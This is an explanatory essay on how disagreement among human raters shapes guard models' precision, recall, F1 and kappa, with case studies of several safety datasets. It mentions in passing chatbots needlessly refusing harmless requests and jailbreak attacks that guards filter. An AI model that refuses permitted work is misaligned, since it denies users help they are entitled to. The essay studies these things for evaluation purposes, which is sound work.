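# Rater disagreement on harm labels and what guard-model precision and recall mean

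## What a guard model's precision and recall compare

A guard model classifies whether a prompt to a language model, the model's response, or the whole exchange is harmful under a written policy. Developers usually report its quality as precision and recall, computed by comparing its labels with those from human raters. Raters often disagree about what is harmful, so both numbers depend on who labeled the dataset as well as on the guard model.

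*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model made by further training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on labelled conversations. The model receives a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed for unsafe content by the categories violated. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as a score, so a developer can flag everything above 0.5 or pick another threshold. Many other guard models have followed. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compares its approach with several, including Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 (which also takes images) and IBM's Granite Guardian.

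Some guard models also detect refusals. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to judge prompt harm, response harm and refusal separately, because judging harm alone can miss a bad answer. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so only the refusal judgment distinguishes them.

Developers use guard models mainly to filter content, supply training rewards and evaluate other models. Rao and colleagues used WildGuard to screen a chat system, which cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team trained a small model with a reward of 1 when Qwen3Guard labeled both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. They then used WildGuard to help measure how safe the trained model had become. They left Qwen3Guard out of this evaluation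 because the model had been trained to get safe labels from it.

### The four counts

A reference label is the dataset label against which evaluators score a guard's verdict. For Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and Inan and colleagues set aside a quarter of them for testing. Rao and colleagues collected answers from three raters per item, who could also answer "unsure". They used the majority answer and dropped items on which no two raters agreed.

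With a reference label and a verdict for every item, four counts describe the result. Hits are items that the guard flags and the reference labels call harmful. False alarms are flagged items with a harmless label. Misses are harmful-labelled items that the guard lets through, and correct passes are the rest. The usual measures follow from these:

- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- Recall = hits / (hits + misses)
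- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes)
- Base rate = (hits + misses) / all items

On its own test set of responses, at a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.900, a recall of 0.867 and an F1 of 0.884. The red team had called 90% of the flagged responses harmful, and Llama Guard flagged 87% of the responses that the red team had called harmful. Neither figure measures whether the red team's labels were correct.

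Published definitions are often unclear about this. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, defines precision as the share of content classified as unsafe that is "truly unsafe". But its notation compares the prediction with a "ground-truth safety label", so a correct prediction counts as an error if the label is wrong.

*ExpGuard* (2026), which tests guards on financial, medical and legal content, reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, so that a guard cannot score well by flagging everything. Aegis-Guard-Defensive caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts when the permitted false-alarm rate was 1% and 75.4% when it was 5%. Some test sets, such as HarmBench, have no items labelled harmless, so the false-alarm rate is undefined. Precision is uninformative there too, because any guard that flags at least one prompt scores 100%.

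The base rate of harmful content varies widely. In the Llama Guard dataset, the red team labeled 53% of the responses harmful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets on one day in 2022 were hateful. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, a lower base rate means lower precision.

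### One guard, two raters

Suppose a guard model classifies 1,000 responses and flags 110. Rater A reads all 1,000 and calls 100 harmful, 80 of which the guard flagged. Rater B reads the same responses and calls 90 harmful, 66 of which the guard flagged.

| | Rater A's labels | Rater B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 66 |
| False alarms | 30 | 44 |
| Misses | 20 | 24 |
| Correct passes | 870 | 866 |
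| Precision | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| False-alarm rate | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Base rate | 10% | 9% |

The guard's verdicts are the same in both columns, but about a quarter of its flags are mistakes by A's labels and 40% are mistakes by B's. A developer might deploy the guard after seeing only A's labels but train it further after seeing only B's.

Guard models are ranked by much smaller differences than this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ranks its own LLaDA-Guard first with an overall F1 of 84.91, ahead of WildGuard at 84.83. That lead is 0.08 of a point, compared with 10 points between the two raters above. The comparison is a little unfair because real reference labels often pool several raters' votes and an overall score covers several datasets, so one person's habits count for less. But in the example, turning one of A's 80 hits into a false alarm lowers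 F1 by about 0.6 of a point. A lead of 0.08 is hard to take seriously without some idea of how much the labels could change.

F1 stays at 0.76 if the guard's verdicts and A's reference labels swap roles. Precision and recall trade values, but F1 doesn't change because its formula treats the two sets of labels alike. It measures how well they agree, not whether either is correct. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, lists "F1-score" as one of several names for the proportion of positive agreement, a measure of how well two observers agree on positive cases. A guard's F1 is the same quantity, with the guard as one of the observers.

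### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. The counts above do not determine how often A and B agree, so suppose that both raters call 70 of the same responses harmful. Then A alone calls 30 harmful, B alone calls 20 harmful, and both call the remaining 880 harmless. They agree on 950 of 1,000 responses, or 95%, yet the guard's F1 differs by ten points depending on which rater's labels are used to score it.

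The figure is high because the harmless responses supply 880 of the 950 agreements. Vanbelle and colleagues show that raw agreement is a weighted average of agreement on positives and agreement on negatives, with weights equal to how often the raters use each label. In the example, agreement is 0.74 on harmful responses and 0.97 on harmless ones, but the harmful responses get a weight of only 9.5%. That weight shrinks as harm becomes rarer, so two raters who each call 1% of items harmful, and never pick the same item, still have a raw agreement of 98%.

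Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, explain the numerator as the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, and the denominator as the agreement beyond chance that perfectly agreeing raters would have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

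Rater A calls 10% of responses harmful, rater B calls 9% harmful, and they agree on 95% of responses. By chance they would both say "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9% of responses and both say "harmless" on 0.90 × 0.91 = 81.9%, so Pe is 0.828. That gives κ = (0.95 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.71. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand through disagreement. A and B disagree on 5% of responses, which is 29% of the 17.2% expected by chance.

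This two-rater version is Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends it to several raters. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averages those shares over all items, and computes chance agreement from all raters' pooled labels. With three raters, a unanimous item counts as 1 and a two-to-one split counts as one third, since only one of the three pairs agrees.

Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet, and on 300,000 of the tweets the raters also marked scams and adult content. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both, but Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the eight languages, was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams, with Indonesian scams as low as 0.13. The researchers attribute the low kappa for scams partly to their rarity and partly to their being harder to label consistently.

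However, kappa can fall sharply just because raters label fewer items harmful, even if their raw agreement stays the same. For two raters who agree on 97% of items, kappa is 0.93 if each calls 30% of items harmful. If each calls only 2% harmful, they would agree on 96% of items by chance, and kappa drops to 0.23.

Statisticians dispute whether that drop is a flaw. An earlier version of Moons and Vandervieren's paper, *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), describes both sides. Gwet finds it unacceptable that the formula treats every rating as random when estimating chance agreement. Kraemer and colleagues answer that any measure will have difficulty showing high reliability when nearly all the items are alike. Readers of a guard's documentation need the label rates to interpret either a kappa or a raw agreement figure. For example, Rao and colleagues' kappa of 0.50 for response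 harm comes from a test set built to contain plenty of harmful items, so the rarity of such items doesn't explain it well.

### Label errors and questions the policy leaves open

Neither precision nor recall shows why two raters differ. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates annotation errors, where a rater gives a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where raters give different labels for valid reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) lists sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults as typical sources of error.

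A reason for a harm label is valid if it follows the label policy, meaning the instructions and harm categories raters use to decide what to call harmful. A label error is a reference label that is wrong under the dataset's own policy. Under Llama Guard's policy, for example, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves is inappropriate if it has no links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. A rater who labels such a reply safe has made an error, whether or not the rule is a good one.

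The policy also covers statements that "could help people plan or execute specific criminal activities", but it does not define how much help is too much. If a response describes how thieves robbed a museum, one rater may think it could help someone plan a similar theft, while another may see it only as history. Both can defend their label from the policy's text.

If A and B label the guard's flagged responses differently because B misread the policy, then 0.73 is the right precision and B's 0.60 needs correcting. If the policy doesn't settle how to label those responses, both figures are accurate, each for one reading of the policy. More checking won't reduce them to one figure until someone rewrites the policy.

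Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested how much rater disagreement is error, using a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for each label. A month or more later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own reason for it. By that test, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one error, but the pairs still averaged 1.5 labels each after the errors were removed. These shares will not carry over to harm labels, because the pairs came from a collection selected for disagreement. They do show that the same data can contain both errors and genuine disagreement, which a kappa would not distinguish.

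*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical diagnostic for whether a labelling task behaves as if there were one shared truth or as if raters differed in a structured way. The Qwen Team built a similar distinction into the output of Qwen3Guard. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", the guard can return "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or that different applications may judge differently. The benchmarks in the team's English comparison have only two labels, so to compute an F1 the team had to count every controversial verdict as either safe or unsafe.

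## Checking how the labels were made

A reader who wants to know what a guard's precision and recall measure can start with six questions about the dataset:

- What did the raters judge? It could be a prompt, a response or a whole exchange. If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the model refuses, the prompt is harmful but the response is not, so the label of the exchange depends on the instructions.
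- Who were the raters? A small team from one country may agree on things that other people would dispute.
- Which label policy did they follow? A policy about offensive language and a policy about dangerous help can give the same text different labels.
- How many raters saw each item? If only one did, nobody can tell which labels are contested.
- How did the team settle conflicts? A majority vote turns a two-to-one split into an ordinary label, while a discussion replaces it with a joint decision.
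- Which items did the team drop, or label without anyone reading them?

Readers also need to know how an agreement figure was calculated. With three raters, "80% agreement" could mean that raters matched in 80% of pairwise comparisons, or that all three matched on 80% of items, which is harder to achieve. Most of the papers below give only a percentage. The kappas were estimated from those percentages by assuming that each percentage describes pairs of raters, and that every rater used the harmful label about as often as it appears in the dataset.

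### ToxicChat

In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled messages that real people typed into an online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. They sampled two weeks of traffic from spring 2023 and kept only the first message of each conversation, so the dataset tests how a guard judges prompts, not responses. They also removed non-English messages and those of fewer than three words.

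Four of the researchers did the labelling because the messages could contain personal information that they didn't want to show to crowdworkers. They took their definition of undesired content from a 2019 competition on detecting offensive language in social media. It covers offensiveness, sexism, hate speech and "some other undesired content". That is a loose policy for judging a chatbot's users, because a polite request for help with a crime isn't offensive in the usual sense but would count as harmful under most guard policies. The researchers also added a separate label for jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content), which make up 1.75% of the dataset.

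All four raters first labelled the same 720 messages as a trial. They agreed on 96.11% and found 7.22% toxic. Because so few were toxic, two raters would agree on 86.6% by chance. Lin and colleagues don't specify whether 96.11% is the agreement between two raters or the share of messages on which all four agreed. Kappa would be about 0.71 in the first case and between 0.81 and 0.85 in the second.

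After the trial, two researchers read each message, and the team discussed every conflict until they agreed. The paper also describes a rule that at least three of the four must agree on a label. That rule can't apply to messages that only two people read, so it may refer to the trial. The team then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages among those they had labelled non-toxic. They describe no similar check of the toxic labels, so this step could correct missed toxicity but not messages wrongly labelled toxic.

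Up to 46% of the labels in ToxicChat were assigned without human review. Lin and colleagues scored the messages with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, and labelled everything below a score of about 0.04 non-toxic. Of the first 7,599 messages, 4,668 fell below this cutoff. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of ToxicChat's toxic messages, but in the trial, messages with very low scores were almost never toxic. The team then labelled another 2,756 messages by hand to enlarge the test set and released 10,166 in total.

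In the trial, the cutoff missed 1 of 48 toxic messages, or 2%. With so few examples, the true rate could be as high as 11%, and the team had chosen the cutoff using the same data. (The trial's toxicity rate implies 52 toxic messages rather than 48, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) At the trial's toxicity rate, the 7,599 messages would include about 550 toxic ones, so a miss rate of 2% to 11% would leave about 11 to 60 of them labelled non-toxic. If a guard correctly flags one of these, the flag counts as a false alarm.

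This is probably a small problem for precision, but the filter matters more for interpreting the agreement figure. The 720 messages in the trial included about 437 easy ones that the later cutoff would have removed. If all 28 disagreements were among the other 283, the raters disagreed on about 10% of those, so agreement on the kind of message that people went on to label was closer to 90% than to 96%. Lin and colleagues scored classifiers only on the part of the test set that people had read. Using the whole test set adds many easy non-toxic messages, which makes a guard's false-alarm rate look lower.

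### BeaverTails

BeaverTails, from Peking University, contains questions paired with a language model's answers. In *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took most of the questions from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful replies, and generated several answers to each with Alpaca-7B, a small model that often complied. They set the sampling temperature to 1.5 to vary the answers, but this also made some of them incoherent, so some raters had to decide whether incoherent text was harmful. Members of the same group later built another dataset and reported that it had 32% less garbled and unclear text than BeaverTails.

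More than 70 crowdworkers, all with at least a college-level education and good English, judged the question-answer pairs. They checked each pair against 14 harm categories, from animal abuse to terrorism, and labeled it safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in all of them. The policy applies to the question and answer together, so a pair with a dangerous question counts as safe if the answer steers the user away from harm. A detailed answer to a question about making methamphetamine makes the pair harmful. A guard that reacts mainly to the question will raise false alarms on safe answers to dangerous questions.

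There are two releases, with very different labels behind them:

- BeaverTails-30k has 30,207 pairs, of which 57% are labelled unsafe. One crowdworker labelled each pair.
- BeaverTails-330k has 333,963 entries, of which 55% are labelled unsafe. They cover only 99,734 distinct pairs, with an average of 3.34 crowdworkers per pair.

The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time. Ji and colleagues give this figure for the 330k release, because agreement can only be measured when an item has more than one label. Two raters would agree on about 51% of pairs by chance, so kappa is about 0.63. ToxicChat's kappa is 0.71. The two datasets are much closer on kappa than on raw agreement, mainly because BeaverTails is more evenly split between safe and unsafe.

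A quality-control department re-evaluated the crowdworkers' labels. Workers who later ranked the answers could also flag labels they thought were wrong, which the research team then corrected. So a label in the 30k release may reflect more than one person's opinion. But a reviewer who sees an existing label is likely to accept it in doubtful cases, and this kind of review doesn't show how often two people labeling independently would have disagreed.

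The description of the 330k release gives no rule for combining several labels on the same pair. If a test set keeps them as separate entries, some pairs will appear once as safe and once as unsafe, and no guard can match both. Anyone reporting a score needs to say which release they used and whether they merged the labels. The main text of the WildGuard paper, for example, lists BeaverTails as a benchmark without naming the release, so it is hard to tell whether WildGuard's F1 of 84.4 measures its match with single crowdworkers or with a pooled judgment.

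### Aegis and Aegis 2.0

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *Aegis*, describe NVIDIA's dataset of about 26,500 examples. Some are prompts alone, and others are conversations of one or more turns. The prompts come from Anthropic's data on harmless behaviour, and a Mistral model wrote the responses. Labels apply to each example as a whole, so a harmful label on a conversation doesn't show whether the user or the model wrote the harmful text.

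A team of about 12 raters labelled the data. Four had engineering backgrounds and eight came from creative writing, and all lived in the United States. They could choose from 13 risk categories, "Safe", or "Needs Caution" for ambiguous text. The instructions told them to consider the speaker's intent and whether the text made them "feel uncomfortable". Discomfort will vary from person to person even if everyone follows the instructions carefully.

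The supervision was closer than in most such projects. At least three raters labelled each example independently. Two or three times a week, the project leads re-examined at least 15% of the finished examples and sent the raters corrections with explanations. Raters also had a full working day between batches to correct their own labels, and group training every two weeks. This should reduce plain mistakes, but raters also learn the leads' view of doubtful cases, so they may agree with one another more than with an outsider who reads the same policy.

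Even so, the reported agreement is only "approximately 74%". Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether raters had to choose the same category or only agree on safe versus unsafe. Given the label frequencies in the dataset, two raters would choose the same one of the 15 labels about 20% of the time by chance, so 74% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.68. They would agree on safe versus unsafe about 50% of the time by chance, which would lower kappa to about 0.48. Depending on which kind of agreement was measured, Aegis's labels could be slightly more consistent than BeaverTails' or clearly less so. It is also unclear whether the team measured agreement before or after the corrections.

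*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) expanded the dataset to 34,248 examples and added separate labels for prompts and responses. But the raters still judged whole dialogues, so the team had to derive the separate labels. Each prompt got the raters' majority label for its dialogue. If that label was safe, the response was also labeled safe. If it was unsafe, the response got the majority label from three language models.

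Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine and the model refuses. Raters may call the dialogue unsafe because of the question. Copying their label to the response would then mark a refusal as harmful. The vote among models is meant to prevent this. A guard trained on the copied labels reached an F1 of only 0.51 on WildGuardTest's responses, while versions trained with the models' labels reached at least 0.74.

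A response in Aegis 2.0 can be labelled harmful only if at least two of three language models classified it as harmful. The Aegis 2.0 team chose these models and their instructions by how well their classifications correlated with WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. The team then tested WildGuard on the finished dataset, where it scored 0.835 on responses, compared with 0.674 for Llama Guard 2. Some of that lead could come from the way the team chose the models, though WildGuard may simply be the better guard.

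Another 5,200 responses are refusals that the team generated with Google's Gemma 2 and labelled safe automatically, without a human rater. They make up 30% of the prompt-response pairs. Most are probably easy to classify, so a guard's false-alarm rate will look better if a test set contains many of them.

The 2025 paper repeats the 74% agreement and the earlier total of 86,736 labels. That total averages 3.3 labels per example across the 26,541 examples in the first paper, but slightly less than three across the 29,048 human-labelled examples in Aegis 2.0, which contradicts the statement that every example had at least three. The total appears to have been carried over from the first paper. The agreement figure may have been too, in which case it doesn't cover the examples added later. It also describes verdicts on dialogues, so it can't show how reliable the response labels are.

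### WildGuardTest

WildGuardTest, the test set for WildGuard, started from 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Language models generated the pairs, which included many jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts that only look dangerous. Three people independently judged each prompt, response and refusal.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. Raters find it easier to agree on whether a model refused than on whether its answer does harm. Rao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human raters on 500 examples from WildGuard's training data. The labels matched for 95% of the examples on refusal and 92% on prompt harm, but only 82% on response harm.

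Rao and colleagues' kappa for response harm is lower than the estimate of 0.63 for BeaverTails, but they measured it on independent verdicts and a deliberately difficult mix of prompts. Because their method is clear, their kappa is more useful than a high agreement percentage reported without a clear method.

After taking the majority vote, the team ran GPT-4 on the dataset and inspected the items where its output differed from the human label. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it misses those that GPT-4 shares with the raters. It can also favour GPT-4, since corrections made this way usually bring the label closer to GPT-4's output. On response harm in WildGuardTest, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 77.3 and the open guard MD-Judge scored 76.8, a gap small enough that a handful of corrected labels could account for it.

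### PKU-SafeRLHF

PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs from the group that made BeaverTails (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *PKU-SAFERLHF*). The group again judged each question and answer together, but moved to 19 harm categories and added three levels of severity. Language models wrote most of the questions, and 28 full-time workers labelled the pairs jointly with an AI system.

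Ji and colleagues say that joint labelling made the labels significantly more consistent than in BeaverTails, but they give no agreement figure in the main text. More consistent labels wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. If workers see a model's suggestion before deciding, they may agree with one another because they all accepted the same suggestion. To test this, some workers would have to label a sample without the model's help.

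The same uncertainty affects scores on the dataset. The team's own guard reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.71 for the original Llama Guard. The team trained its guard on labels made by the same process as the test labels, so the guard could score higher by reproducing the labelling model's tendencies as well as by recognising harm.

### The datasets side by side

An asterisk in the table marks a kappa estimated from the published percentage and label frequencies. The last column lists what each paper's main text omits.

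| Dataset | What raters judged | Human labels per item | How the team settled conflicts | Agreement on harm | Kappa | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | User's first message | Two, or none below the Perspective cutoff | Discussion | 96.11% (trial only) | 0.71* | Whether agreement is between pairs or all four raters |
| BeaverTails-30k | Question and answer together | One | Quality-control review | None | None | How often reviewers changed a label |
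| BeaverTails-330k | Question and answer together | 3.34 on average | Not reported | 81.68% | 0.63* | How agreement was computed, and how to merge labels |
| Aegis | Prompt or whole conversation | At least three | Not reported | About 74% | 0.48* or 0.68* | Whether agreement is on categories or safe/unsafe |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompt or whole dialogue | About three, or none for synthetic refusals | Majority vote, then three models for responses in unsafe dialogues | About 74% | As for Aegis | Human agreement on response labels |
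| WildGuardTest | Prompt and response separately | Three | Majority vote | Kappa only | 0.55 for prompts, 0.50 for responses | Raw agreement, and how many labels changed after the GPT-4 check |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Question and answer together | Not reported | Not reported | None | None | Any agreement figure, and how people and the AI system divided the work |

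## Finding out why raters disagreed

A kappa of 0.50, like WildGuardTest's for response harm, could come from careless raters, a vague policy or sincere differences of opinion. Better supervision would reduce carelessness and rewriting the policy would make it clearer, but neither would settle a difference of opinion.

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult and gives no other information. The model gives the amount above which the drug can damage the liver, and advises anyone who has taken more to get medical help at once. The exchange is dual-use, meaning that the same answer could protect one person and help another do harm. A worried parent, a nursing student or someone planning suicide could have asked for it. Ten raters judge the response, and four call it harmful. At least five causes could produce this split, and each has its own test:

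| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and self-inconsistency | Ask the same raters again weeks later | Raters change their own labels |
| Unclear policy | Tighten the wording and relabel | Most of the disagreement disappears |
| Missing context | Add the context and relabel | Raters agree once they know who is asking |
| Different severity thresholds | Ask for a grade instead of yes or no | Raters give similar grades but draw the line in different places |
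| Different values or experience | Compare groups of raters | Groups differ consistently on the same items |

Raters can disagree on the same item for several reasons. Checking for slips first makes sense, because careless answers can look like disagreement from any other cause.

### Slips and self-inconsistency

One of the four raters may have clicked the wrong button, or judged the question instead of the response. To find out, the team can show the raters the same response again after they have had time to forget it. If a rater switches to "harmless", the first label didn't record a settled view.

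Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, ran this test on hate speech. Twenty-two German speakers who were fluent in English labelled 96 texts, then labelled them again at least two weeks later. They repeated their own label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Half of the texts came back in the other language, but that doesn't explain the inconsistency, because raters repeated their label slightly less often (72.3%) on texts that came back in the same language.

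The least consistent rater matched their earlier labels on 20% of texts. Random guessing would give about 50%, so this rater may have mixed up the answer options, which the researchers had shuffled.

Two different raters agreed on 64.2% of texts. Comparing this with self-agreement gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from inconsistency. Suppose that rater i calls a text hateful with probability pᵢ each time they see it, and rater j does so with probability pⱼ. Then:

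- Rater i's two answers differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
- The answers of i and j differ with probability pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) + pⱼ(1 − pᵢ). This equals the average of their self-disagreement rates plus (pᵢ − pⱼ)².

So lasting differences between raters add only the gap between how often raters disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. In this study, that gap is 35.8% minus 25.5%, or about 10 percentage points. Inconsistency alone would produce the other 25.5 points, about 70% of the disagreement. This assumes that a rater's two answers are independent. If raters remembered some of their first answers, they were even less consistent than they appeared.

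Closely supervised raters of guard datasets are probably more consistent than these raters, who had only a short definition of hate speech and two examples. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study of abusive language in which closely supervised experts agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89. Pooling votes also makes labels more stable. The majority label stayed the same on 88.4% of texts, but that was a majority of 22 raters, and most guard datasets have about three per item.

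If many of the ten raters change their labels when they rate the paracetamol response again, the response is probably ambiguous or hard to judge. If all ten repeat their labels, the split is stable and needs another explanation.

### An unclear policy

The policy might prohibit "information that facilitates self-harm" but leave raters to decide whether ordinary safety information counts. To test whether this caused the disagreement, the team could add a rule that a response may give overdose thresholds if it advises medical help and the user hasn't expressed a wish to self-harm. It would then randomly assign new raters to the old or new wording. If only the raters using the new wording agree, the old wording caused the disagreement.

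The closest real example, *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024), lacks that random assignment. It sorted 21,504 responses from Meta's Llama models into six types, including answers, refusals and harmful refusals. Two of the researchers labelled each response. For one Llama 2 model, they disagreed on about 8% of responses before they wrote guidelines and about 3% afterwards. The guidelines probably helped, but the raters had also had more practice by then.

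Most of the disagreements weren't about harm either. Of the 204 cases of three common kinds that the researchers counted for this model, 159 were about how well the model had answered and only 45 were about whether a refusal was harmful.

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, reached much higher agreement with strict guidelines. Three trained raters each judged all 3,000 responses that 15 language models gave to 100 dangerous prompts. The team had revised the guidelines through several rounds of testing to settle edge cases. All three raters agreed on 92% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.83.

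Strict guidelines and easy prompts would both raise kappa, so either or both could explain the difference between this and WildGuardTest's 0.50. The team chose clear-cut prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, while WildGuardTest includes many prompts designed to be hard to judge. This study doesn't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the prompts.

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset records which of two model responses crowdworkers preferred. Anthropic deliberately gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm, and when asked to provoke harmful replies, some wrote about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. But written categories don't guarantee agreement. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the responses that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful, sorting them into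 acceptable, unhelpful and harmful. When the auditors labelled 400 of these a second time, Cohen's kappa was only 0.50.

The auditors suggest that the small sample and the raters' backgrounds explain the low kappa. But a small sample makes kappa less certain without lowering it, and 400 items are enough to put it roughly between 0.43 and 0.57. The auditors also find it reassuring that the totals barely changed, such as the 184 unhelpful responses in one round and 183 in the other. Similar totals don't show that the labels agreed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With these totals, a kappa of 0.50 means that about 120 of the 400 responses got different labels. Two sets of labels with the same totals can therefore still give a guard very different scores.

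### Missing context

Raters don't know who asked a question about paracetamol, so one may picture a parent who has found an open packet and another a suicidal teenager. They could then disagree about the label even if they share the same values and follow the same policy.

The team can test this by writing two versions of the conversation, one in which the user first says they are writing a leaflet for a pharmacy and one in which they first say they no longer want to live. If all ten raters call the response harmless in the pharmacy version and harmful in the other, missing context explains the original split.

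Raters' comments suggest that they often fill such gaps themselves. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint. Raters marked it as violent 28 times and as not harmful four times, and one commented that without the explanation, people would take the paint for blood. Other raters assumed unidentified flags were American, or made up a story about an animal on a road. Some also judged the prompt, although they were told to focus on the image.

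This is evidence about how raters think. It can't be used to estimate how often context changes a label, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare ratings of the same image with and without an explanation. Comments were also optional, and a third of the raters left none. People who rate text may behave differently from those who rate images.

### Different severity thresholds

Two raters may agree that the paracetamol response carries a small risk, but one may call any risk harmful while the other uses the word only for serious danger. A yes-or-no label makes them look further apart than they are. To test for this, the team can ask raters for a grade from 0 (no harm) to 4 (extreme harm). If all ten raters choose 1 or 2, they mostly agree about the response and differ on how much risk counts as harmful. If six choose 0 and four choose 4, they disagree about the response itself.

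Raters may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 2 is another's 3. Comparing grades across many items helps to detect this. If two raters put the items in nearly the same order but one always gives higher grades, they probably have different thresholds.

A grade also depends on whether raters consider their own view of the harm or other people's. Wang and colleagues asked raters to grade, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it. Men's grades averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. If a policy doesn't specify whose view to use, raters have to choose.

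### Different values or experience

Two raters may understand the policy and imagine the same user but still disagree. A nurse may see overdose thresholds as basic safety information, while someone who has lost a relative to an overdose may think a chatbot should never provide them. To test for such differences, the team needs enough raters from each group to label the same items, which requires far more than three raters per item.

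Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues give an example from their work on Llama. A model had written that a man named Tanaka had never been to Lebanon because he was too busy with his job as a ninja. A rater with an East Asian background considered this harmful, while a North African rater didn't flag it. Two raters are too few to establish a difference between groups, but a team without the first rater might never have discussed the sentence.

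Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, in *DICES Dataset* (2023), collected enough ratings to compare groups. People had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies, and raters judged the last reply in each conversation. There are two sets:

- DICES-990 has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.
- DICES-350 has 350 conversations with about 120 ratings each. All 123 raters lived in the United States, and each rated every conversation.

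The team removed 19 raters from its analysis of DICES-350 for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy violations. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict unsafe. About 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

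Comparisons between groups depended partly on the measure of agreement. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere beliefs from rater error or poor task design, so a difference between groups could come from values or from how each group understood the questions.

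In Wang and colleagues' image ratings, the gap between harm to oneself and harm to others was smaller for women than for men. The researchers tested whether this was because many of the sexual images showed women. After they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, the difference between men and women was almost the same.

### Crowd raters and experts

Every conversation in DICES-350 also has an expert label. One of Google's trust and safety specialists, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, assigned the label, and a pool of five experts checked it.

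The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts said "unsafe" in about 105 conversations (30%), and only the crowd did in about 14 (4%). Occasional slips by crowd raters can't explain this, because such errors mostly cancel out in a vote among about 100 people. The experts may have known the policy better, recognised dangers the crowd missed, or set a lower threshold for harm. Giving crowd raters the experts' guidelines would test whether knowledge of the policy mattered, and asking both groups to grade how harmful each conversation was would test the threshold.

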